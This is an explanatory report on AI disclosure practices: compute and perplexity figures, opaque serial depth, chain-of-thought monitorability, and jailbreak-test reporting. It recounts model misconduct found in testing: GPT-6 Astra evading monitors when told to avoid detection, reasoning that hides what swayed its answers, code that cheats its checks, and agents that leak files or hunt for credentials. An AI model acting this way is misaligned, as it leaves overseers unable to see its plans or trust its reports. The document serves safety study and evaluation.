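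Token counts are also an imprecise way to compare how much text two models were trained on. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer fits more text into each token than most do. With any of the other tokenizers its developers tried, the same text would have come to more than 15 trillion tokens, so a comparison based on token counts could be wrong by a fifth or more. The compute estimate is still sound because it depends on the number of tokens the model processed.

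Training compute is at best a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining compute than DeepSeek-V3, yet it outperformed V3.2, which came after V3 and has as many active parameters. Publishing the compute figure also helps competitors estimate a company's budget and, alongside test results, how efficient its methods are.

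### An open-weight report beside a system card

These calculations are possible because DeepSeek published the numbers. Its report also covers the attention design, the training schedule, the training software, and two fixes for unstable training runs. Anyone can download the weights and confirm the basic structure. The report describes tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, long documents, Chinese writing and office work, but its table of contents lists no section on safety.

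The "Model Data and Training" section of the GPT-6 Astra card has three short paragraphs. It doesn't describe the architecture or give outsiders enough information to estimate the training compute.

The rest of the card contains much of what DeepSeek's table of contents lacks. A company choosing a model for the office agent would learn, for example, that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. For DeepSeek-V4, the company would have to run such a test itself, which it could do because the weights are public. The OpenAI card is therefore more useful for this purpose, though it reveals far less about how the model works.

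The same imbalance appears in smaller projects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture. About 65% discussed safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 20% discussed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One likely reason is that users need to know a model's structure to run it but can run it without safety information.

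Developers can also publish architectural details after they release a model. Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3 with a promise to provide the details of its architecture later. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the weights and a detailed technical report followed on 27 July. Until then, customers could not examine the structure of the model they were using.

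### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Compute and parameter counts describe what went into a model. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies also compare how well their pretrained models predict unseen text.

For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over all *N* tokens, and perplexity is a way of restating it:

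loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a loss, or log-perplexity, of about 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, along with models that are harder to audit and more likely to recognise tests. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which companies would not cross until they had reached a specific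 milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

The same day, Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives the word "spreadsheet" a probability of 1 in 16. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens with a probability of 1 in 4 each, the perplexity is 4, even though the model predicts the word equally well. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Companies would also have to use the same test text.

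Deliberate manipulation of perplexity is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter a probability of zero. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need access to the training data and methods. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one measure among several, if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

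On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using loss as a limit partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining.

Anthropic's figures show how much this omission matters. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Sina Finance column, puts the loss of both models between 0.902 and 0.904, and says GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but a capability score of only 137. A minimum permitted loss of 0.88 would therefore have stopped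 GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Between Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, the capability score also rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods.

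Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties, so the two companies agree that the gap exists and differ mainly over how much it matters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On that evidence, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies directly to closed models, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into later training.

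The less accurate of two models can also have the better (lower) perplexity, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models each make ten predictions with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so the answer it rates more likely is always correct, and its perplexity is 1.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% nine times and 40% once. It gets one prediction wrong, but its perplexity is only 1.11 because it gave the right answer such a high probability in the other nine.

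Perplexity figures are probably most useful for tracking one company's progress over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and rapid improvement since GPT-5.3. He warns that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer. If the trend is real, outsiders could see from the graph that progress had sped up, which no system card had reported, but not whether any of the models was safe.

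Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes other measurements of that pace. In it, the company reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Unlike perplexity, these figures describe how a company works, so they can cover all of development, including reinforcement learning.

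### Which details bear on safety

An architectural detail is generally worth publishing if a difference in it would change which tests a reader asks for or which safeguards could work. Lasting memory meets this standard because a model that has it needs tests that run over several sessions. Input types, context length, the kind of channel between copies of the model, and the rules for switching between models also meet it. A model's ancestry is worth publishing when an earlier model had known faults. The number of blocks is useful mainly as part of a fuller account of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

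The total parameter count, the number of experts and the exact method of compressing attention are of little use to readers who want to know whether a closed product is safe. Researchers need these details to build on a model, and for open weights the total parameter count helps show who could run a copy. Training compute and perplexity help decide which models deserve scrutiny, but they do little to predict its results.

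Disclosing the details that matter most for safety often gives little away to competitors. For example, a developer can say that its agent keeps notes for 30 days, or that copies of the agent communicate only in text, without helping anyone build a rival model. DeepSeek's methods for more efficient attention and more stable training are far more useful to competitors, but customers can learn almost nothing about safety from them. A company can therefore protect its trade secrets and still answer most of the questions on which a safety claim depends.

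A complete description of a model's architecture is not enough to predict its behavior, because the architecture allows many possible calculations and the parameters determine which ones the model carries out. Before training, V4-Pro had the same 61 blocks as the finished model but could produce only gibberish because its parameters were random. DeepSeek's specialist models for mathematics and coding began as copies of one base model and came to behave differently because DeepSeek trained them on different tasks. Further training could also teach a model to comply with requests it used to refuse, without changing its architecture.

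On a test of how often models give false answers, K2-Horizon gave them less often than the three closed models it was compared with, although all three answered more questions correctly. A reader might have expected the gap in knowledge from K2-Horizon's modest number of active parameters, but nothing in its architecture would have suggested the lower rate of false answers, which was found only through testing.

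## Disclosing how much a model can reason without writing it down

If the model plans a leak without writing about it, the office agent's monitor can't detect the plan. The developer therefore needs to know how much reasoning the model can do between one written token and the next.

### Why hard problems push models to write

Some problems split into parts that a computer can work on at the same time. To find the cheapest of 64 printers, it can compare prices in 32 pairs, then compare the cheaper printer from each pair in 16 new pairs, and so on, finishing after six rounds. Other problems have to be solved one step at a time. To work out what a computer program will print, a reader usually has to follow it line by line, because each line can depend on the result of the one before.

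A standard transformer has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more steps in a row than its blocks allow. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) connects this limit to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. If widely believed conjectures hold, some problems that an ordinary computer can solve quickly step by step cannot be solved by any process with few steps in a row. One of them is a standard form of planning under uncertainty, so a shallow model should struggle to do much planning in a single pass. The theory doesn't give an exact limit for a particular model.

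In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why reading the chain of thought works as a safety check. The first is that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and the second is that models are bad at keeping information out of the chain of thought even when told to. Korbak also listed threats to this check, including a move to latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers instead of readable text.

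Recurrent depth, which means running each token through the same blocks repeatedly, is a modest step toward models that reason without writing it down. Researchers call a model built this way a looped transformer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka traces the idea to a 2018 design called the Universal Transformer.

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to use looping. A model that runs 22 blocks twice needs about half as many block parameters as one with 44 separate blocks, so it uses less memory, though it does about the same amount of computation. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka describes, compared looped and conventional models with similar computation per token. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. In an earlier study, looping improved models' performance on multi-step mathematics but barely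 changed how much information they could store.

### Counting the steps

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps a model can carry out without passing through readable text. The simplest way to measure it is to count each use of a transformer block as one step.

A conventional model with 22 blocks has a depth of 22. To write 500 tokens, it uses its blocks 11,000 times in a row, but it produces a readable token after every 22 uses.

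Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026, runs its 22 blocks twice for each token, so its depth is 44. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking runs 48 blocks four times, for a depth of 192. Its design lets it take its output from an earlier pass, but the released software runs all four anyway.

The number of passes can also be a setting. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, describes a research model with two opening blocks, four looped blocks and two closing ones. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops. With 8 loops, its depth is 2 + (4 × 8) + 2 = 36 blocks, and with 64 loops it is 260. The developer of a product with this design would need to publish the highest setting in use, because the same weights could run at different depths for different customers.

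| Design | Blocks | How the model uses them | Longest chain without readable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 22 | Once | 22 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | Twice | 44 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | Once | 96 |
| Ouro-Thinking | 48 | Four times | 192 |
| 2025 research model, highest setting above | 8 | Four of the blocks 64 times, the others once | 260 |
| Hypothetical model that passes its internal state along 1,000 tokens | 22 | Twice per token | 44,000 |

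Looping does not necessarily make a model deep. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model, has less than half the depth of GPT-3, which has no loops. Disclosing that a model uses recurrent depth is therefore of little use unless the developer also states how deep it is.

Depth grows much faster if internal numbers carry over from one token to the next. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a research design from August 2026, each pass starts from the new token combined with the final internal state of the previous pass. If a model with 44 steps per token processed 1,000 tokens this way, its longest hidden chain would be 44 × 1,000 = 44,000 steps. It would still write a token after every 44 steps, but information could also return from the top of the stack to the bottom through the carried-over state.

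Less obvious choices can have a similar effect. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, each of the two passes keeps its own store of attention entries for earlier tokens. According to Raschka, the model's developers also tried sharing one store between both passes, which halved the memory but made the model worse. In some designs of a shared store, the first pass on a new token might be able to read entries that the second pass saved for earlier tokens. Late results for one token would then feed into early steps for the next, and the hidden chain could grow with the length of the text. Readers could not rule this out if a developer disclosed only "22 blocks, used twice".

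### Google DeepMind's measure

Counting blocks works well only when the blocks are alike. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that nobody has settled what a layer is, or whether an attention operation should count for more than a simpler one. They therefore treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and measure depth by counting the operations along the longest path from input to output.

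Each operation takes at most two inputs. Adding up 8 numbers therefore takes three operations in a row, since a circuit can add them in pairs at the same time, and adding up 4,096 takes only 12. For a model that computes a function *f*, the definition is:

depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

Taking the minimum keeps a wasteful arrangement of the same calculation from inflating the figure. The circuit must also stay within a reasonable size, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Opaque serial depth measures only the stretches of the circuit between points the researchers mark as interpretable, such as the tokens a model writes.

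Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large model is probably infeasible, so the published depths are upper limits. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Only 340 of those 11,662 steps depend on the length of the text.

Google DeepMind also released a program that calculates depth from a model's code in seconds, a task that took the researchers hours by hand. The program's figures for Gemma 3 were 27% to 29% higher than the researchers' own. If one company used the program and another calculated by hand, two identical models would appear to differ in depth by more than a quarter.

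How deeply a model can reason without writing anything down depends on its design. In a conventional transformer, this depth grows roughly in line with the number of layers. If the chain of thought consists of internal numbers instead of text, the depth is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. If the model can save internal numbers in a lasting memory and build on them later, the architecture sets no limit on the depth.

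Any estimate of how much a model can reason without writing it down depends, however, on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or asking whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing. They acknowledge that neither approach gives a clean definition and that both call for judgement.

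### Redwood Research's version

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, replaced much of that judgement with rules that a company can apply before it trains a model. Their paper comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under its rules, text counts as a readable break in the chain if three conditions hold:

- The model first learned to produce that text by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose.
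- The developer has not added new kinds of output, such as raw internal numbers or invented tokens with no human meaning.
- The developer has not trained the model to use ordinary words as a code for something else, such as its own internal states.

The researchers call the result NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. For a conventional transformer it is roughly:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

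*L* is the number of blocks, *d* is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, keeps 12,288 numbers per token and can read 2,048 tokens:

96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 96 × 84 = 8,064

Doubling *d* would raise this figure by only about 5%, while running the blocks twice would double it to about 16,000. If GPT-3 carried its internal state across 1,000 tokens, the figure would exceed 8 million.

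According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly added steps by having models write more. A large jump in depth would therefore stand out.

The measure covers whole systems as well as single models. The office agent's depth stays the same if it keeps written notes, summarises its earlier work in words or sends text messages to other copies of itself. If it stores or exchanges internal numbers, its depth is the length of the longest chain through those numbers.

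The rules are deliberately lenient about training. A chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, or if a developer has trained the model to make it look tidy. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a figure that companies could calculate before training, when nobody can tell how legible the text will be.

The circuit method gives both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 an unusually high depth for their number of layers, but for different reasons. The researchers attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result to a flaw in their definition, since the model contains long sequences of operations that involve very little computation. Kimi K3's result comes from the Gated DeltaNets in some of its layers, and the researchers think the extra depth is a genuine, if limited, concern. A reader who saw only the two figures could not tell these cases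 apart.

### What Redwood wants companies to report

Redwood Research proposed a way for companies to use such a measure on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report the rough range of depths across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that never leave the company, partly because a hard-to-monitor design is easiest to drop early on. Ideally, companies would also say whether copies of a model communicate, or share memories, in internal numbers.

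Redwood suggests that companies publish how they calculate depth and state each model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, calculated the same way. A company might report, for example, that its deepest widely used model is 1.8 times as deep as Gemma 3 27B. Competitors would learn little from this, since they could not tell whether the company had looped the model's blocks or added more of them.

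Independent evaluators would verify the figures, and Redwood thinks they could do so without seeing the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough if employees could also alert the evaluators to false statements. That would protect trade secrets, but the check would be limited by what employees knew and were willing to say.

Besides depth, the proposal would have companies share evidence on how monitorable their models are and how this varies with architecture and training, about every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. Each company would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, it would disclose roughly how much of its research computing goes into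 those risky architectures.

Redwood acknowledges that depth misses some kinds of hidden communication. Copies of a model that share parts of their stored attention entries could pass information out of sight while adding little to the measured depth. Sheffield and colleagues note that when models are already deeply recurrent, NLS depth also does not register a switch from exchanging text to exchanging internal numbers, though the switch would leave investigators with no messages to read.

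Redwood suggests that, in addition or instead, companies test how well models do when they aren't allowed to write out any reasoning. A company would have to report any new method that improved those scores much faster than it improved the model's overall ability.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Researchers at the leading companies had already called for such reporting. The July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its authors, including Jakub Pachocki, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, among other organizations. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the paper asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. The EU's code of practice has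 since made this reporting part of a filing.

OpenAI published its first set of monitorability tests that December. In April 2026, it released most of the test data and the scoring code so that others could run the tests (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth. The concern was what would happen if companies took the technique much further. The article said it was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

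Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's measure, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He inferred from the article that Astra's recurrence was limited, and he mainly feared that later models would reason almost entirely in internal numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, at first posted only expletives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was right, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

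Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting, and that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication, *Transformer*, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

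If Pachocki counted every hidden path, his statement rules out the design that people feared most, a model that passes its internal state along thousands of tokens and would therefore be thousands of times as deep as GPT-4. Readers still can't calculate Astra's depth from the statement, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's. The statement also doesn't compare Astra with the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues think those models may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. They calculate that even a doubling would equal years of growth at the usual pace.

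The statement does not confirm that Astra has loops, either. Raschka thinks it very likely does, but notes that a company could also double a model's depth with twice as many ordinary blocks.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's system card for Astra, which appeared on 3 September, reports at length on monitorability, using tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, had developed. Astra performs a task, and a second model acts as a monitor and answers a question about what Astra did. The tests are of three types:

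- In intervention tests, the testers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the answer.
- In process tests, only a few methods can solve the problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict some property of the result, such as whether a piece of code cheats to pass its checks.

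The score combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of other cases that it correctly clears:

score = share caught × share correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

OpenAI found that Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. More of them were also empty or nearly empty than Sol's. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, Astra's scores mostly recovered.

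Two sets of tests covered destructive actions and health questions to which the testers added a patient's opinion. The testers' changes shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of those changes. A monitor that reads such an explanation could easily miss the real influence.

Astra's scores recovered when its chains were longer, but that helps only those who run the model at settings that produce long chains. At medium effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's, and it scored lower in almost every test. A company that used the office agent at medium effort would get less protection from a chain-of-thought monitor than the results for long chains suggest.

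Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. After looking at individual cases, OpenAI concluded that some of this improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. It attributed some of the rest to quirks of the tests. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's working monitors do, generally did worse with Astra. In tests where it was told to avoid detection, Astra evaded some monitors more often than Sol did, though not on tasks it could complete only with written reasoning.

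The UK AI Security Institute tested how much mathematics Astra could do without a chain of thought. It reported the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with unclear meanings, although people could generally still follow it.

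### Whether looping caused the change

OpenAI says in the card that it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought contains. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. But this assurance is about controllability, and most of the drop in monitorability came from shorter chains. Pachocki claimed more broadly in his post that monitorability was declining for reasons that did not depend on architecture, and he promised to explain them soon.

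Raschka also doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning. He accepts that extra computation before each token might let a model write less, but he thinks shorter reasoning is mainly a sign of a more capable model that makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its smaller sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, which uses about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance. He argues that few people would conclude from this that Sol is much harder to interpret.

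His comparison shows that models can write less without any change in architecture, but a monitor still has less to read, whatever the cause. The only direct experiment he cites is small. A full-bandwidth transformer with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the difference disappeared after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

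Pachocki's promised explanation came on 6 September. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gives three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AIs. Much of that communication needs supervision, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself free of training pressure.
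- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Architecture is not on the list, and the essay does not discuss loops or depth.

OpenAI's system card connects the second and third causes, reporting that the rise in controllability was correlated with the rise in what Astra can do without written reasoning. Looping could still have contributed. If *SMELT* is right, looping improves pretraining, so it could make a model better at both unwritten reasoning and predicting text.

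A more direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have loops, and compare their monitorability. OpenAI may have run a test like this, since it had some basis for being "quite confident", but it has not published one for Astra. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still considered the cause unclear and thought greater depth could have been a significant factor.

OpenAI has therefore delivered part of what it promised. It has explained why it thinks monitorability is falling, but it has not published Astra's depth, GPT-4's depth or the number of times Astra runs its blocks. OpenAI also says in the system card that it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. It gives no figure for that limit, so readers cannot check the next model against it. OpenAI says it will share more about its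 approach in the coming months.

### Depth compared with measured monitorability

A company can calculate depth before training, while it can still change the design. The figure does not depend on which test questions are chosen, and a model cannot alter it by behaving differently when it detects a test. Depth also provides a warning about designs that nobody yet knows how to test properly. If a company announced a model 1,000 times as deep as GPT-4, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its chain of thought even if every monitorability score were high.

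But depth indicates only the maximum length of a hidden chain of steps, not how the model uses it. Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's and perhaps three times its predecessors', yet its time horizon without written reasoning was almost nine times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that increase may come from problems in Astra's training data, and nobody knows exactly how unwritten ability grows with depth. Still, someone who knew only the depth figure would probably have expected a much smaller increase, and would have learned nothing about the empty chains of thought.

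Measured monitorability captures those changes directly, so it is more informative about a finished product, but it is easier to misread. Scores depend on the tasks, the monitor and the amount of reasoning, so a single average could hide most of what OpenAI found. OpenAI's experiments also suggest that a model could lower its own score when told to, and the company warns that a misaligned model might mislead its testers this way. Finally, the scores apply only to the model as tested, so if a developer tests a looped model with 8 passes and later sells it with 64, the old results may no longer hold.

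Disclosing the model's depth would do little to support the developer's claim about the office agent. To leak a file, the model only needs to follow a hidden instruction, open the file and send it, and even a shallow model could do that without writing a plan. The developer could better support its claim by publishing the share of planted leaks that its monitor caught at each effort level customers can choose, along with how often the chain of thought was empty. Low depth would be stronger evidence for a claim that an agent working alone for a week could not secretly carry out a complicated scheme, because such a scheme would probably need more consecutive steps than the model could take without writing some down.

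## Reporting tests of robustness and safe behaviour

Test scores, such as the share of planted leaks that a monitor catches, are easy to misread. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 had both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In that version of the test, the model picked one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The first format may have been too easy to show this difference, making it look as if a potentially dangerous skill had stopped improving. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to argue that developers should explain any change they make to a standard test.

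### What to report with a score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published standard for such reports, and draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28-item checklist covers the purpose of the test, the number of questions, the scoring, the graders, the exact model version, the safeguards in force, the number of runs and the uncertainty. The checklist also includes what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote that down in advance. A developer can withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

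Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found seven criteria that none of the three met. None included an example question or an explanation of what would have overturned its conclusions. Google DeepMind also left out the scores of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added them, the scores showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the others.

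OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much several of these items can matter. In workplace tests designed to tempt an agent into mistakes, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%, a drop of 82%. Those figures are for models without the confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a drop of about 63%. Customers need the figures with the policy because users get it by default.

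Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous questions can seem to know less than it does. On 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is probably between the two, so if a report gave only one score, whether Astra appeared to reach the warning level would depend on how refusals were counted.

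Overlap between a test and the training data can inflate scores. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on a test built from known software flaws, but succeeded on at most 5.5% of a version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI suspects that exposure to the older flaws inflated the first score. That exposure may not explain the whole gap, since the newer flaws may be harder and the older test gives partial credit.

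The choice of test questions can reverse the result of a test. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, checked one small open-weight model for stereotypes about four demographic groups. The rate of stereotyped words exceeded 5% for every group when the model continued stories, but stayed below 5% for every group when it wrote personnel memos. An auditor who used only one task could have honestly published either result, depending on the task.

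A report should include the results that got worse. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra searched for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average safety score on cybersecurity requests from real chats fell from 0.983 to 0.970. OpenAI published both results, which makes the improvements it reported easier to believe.

STREAM rates the report, not the test, so a developer could complete every item for a poor test. Its first version also covers only sets of questions about chemistry and biology. Later guidance is broader. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers automated tests of any kind, from choosing a test to finding errors in its code. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state which uses of a system a test is meant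 to inform. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading AI conference enforce such rules.

Readers of robustness test results need facts about the attacker that a checklist for question sets does not cover, including whether the developer trained the model against the same attacker, whether the attacker could adapt, and how many attempts it had.

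### Jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra

For its simplest robustness test, OpenAI instructed AI models to write jailbreaks that would get past earlier GPT models. The table gives the share of this fixed set that each tested model refused with the production safeguards off.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 95% interval for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 95.6% to 98.7% |
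| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 92.5% to 96.8% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.9% to 99.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |

The interval widths suggest about 400 prompts in each category, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for gains this large. But OpenAI built the set from attacks aimed at earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, and the company warns that Sol's scores do not represent its performance in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the cybersecurity figures, 91.5% against Sol's 59%, in a sentence without that warning. Someone who read only that sentence might conclude that Sol complies with two in five forbidden requests.

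Astra's high scores might also reflect familiarity with the attacker used in training, since a model trained against one attacker may remain weak against others. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. The table combines the two halves, but readers can still calculate the worst case for the unfamiliar half. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, so if all of those failures came from the unfamiliar half, it refused 83% of that half. The same calculation gives about 95% for high-risk biology. Even in this case, most of the improvement carried over to the unfamiliar attacker. Publishing the results for each half separately would give readers the actual rates.

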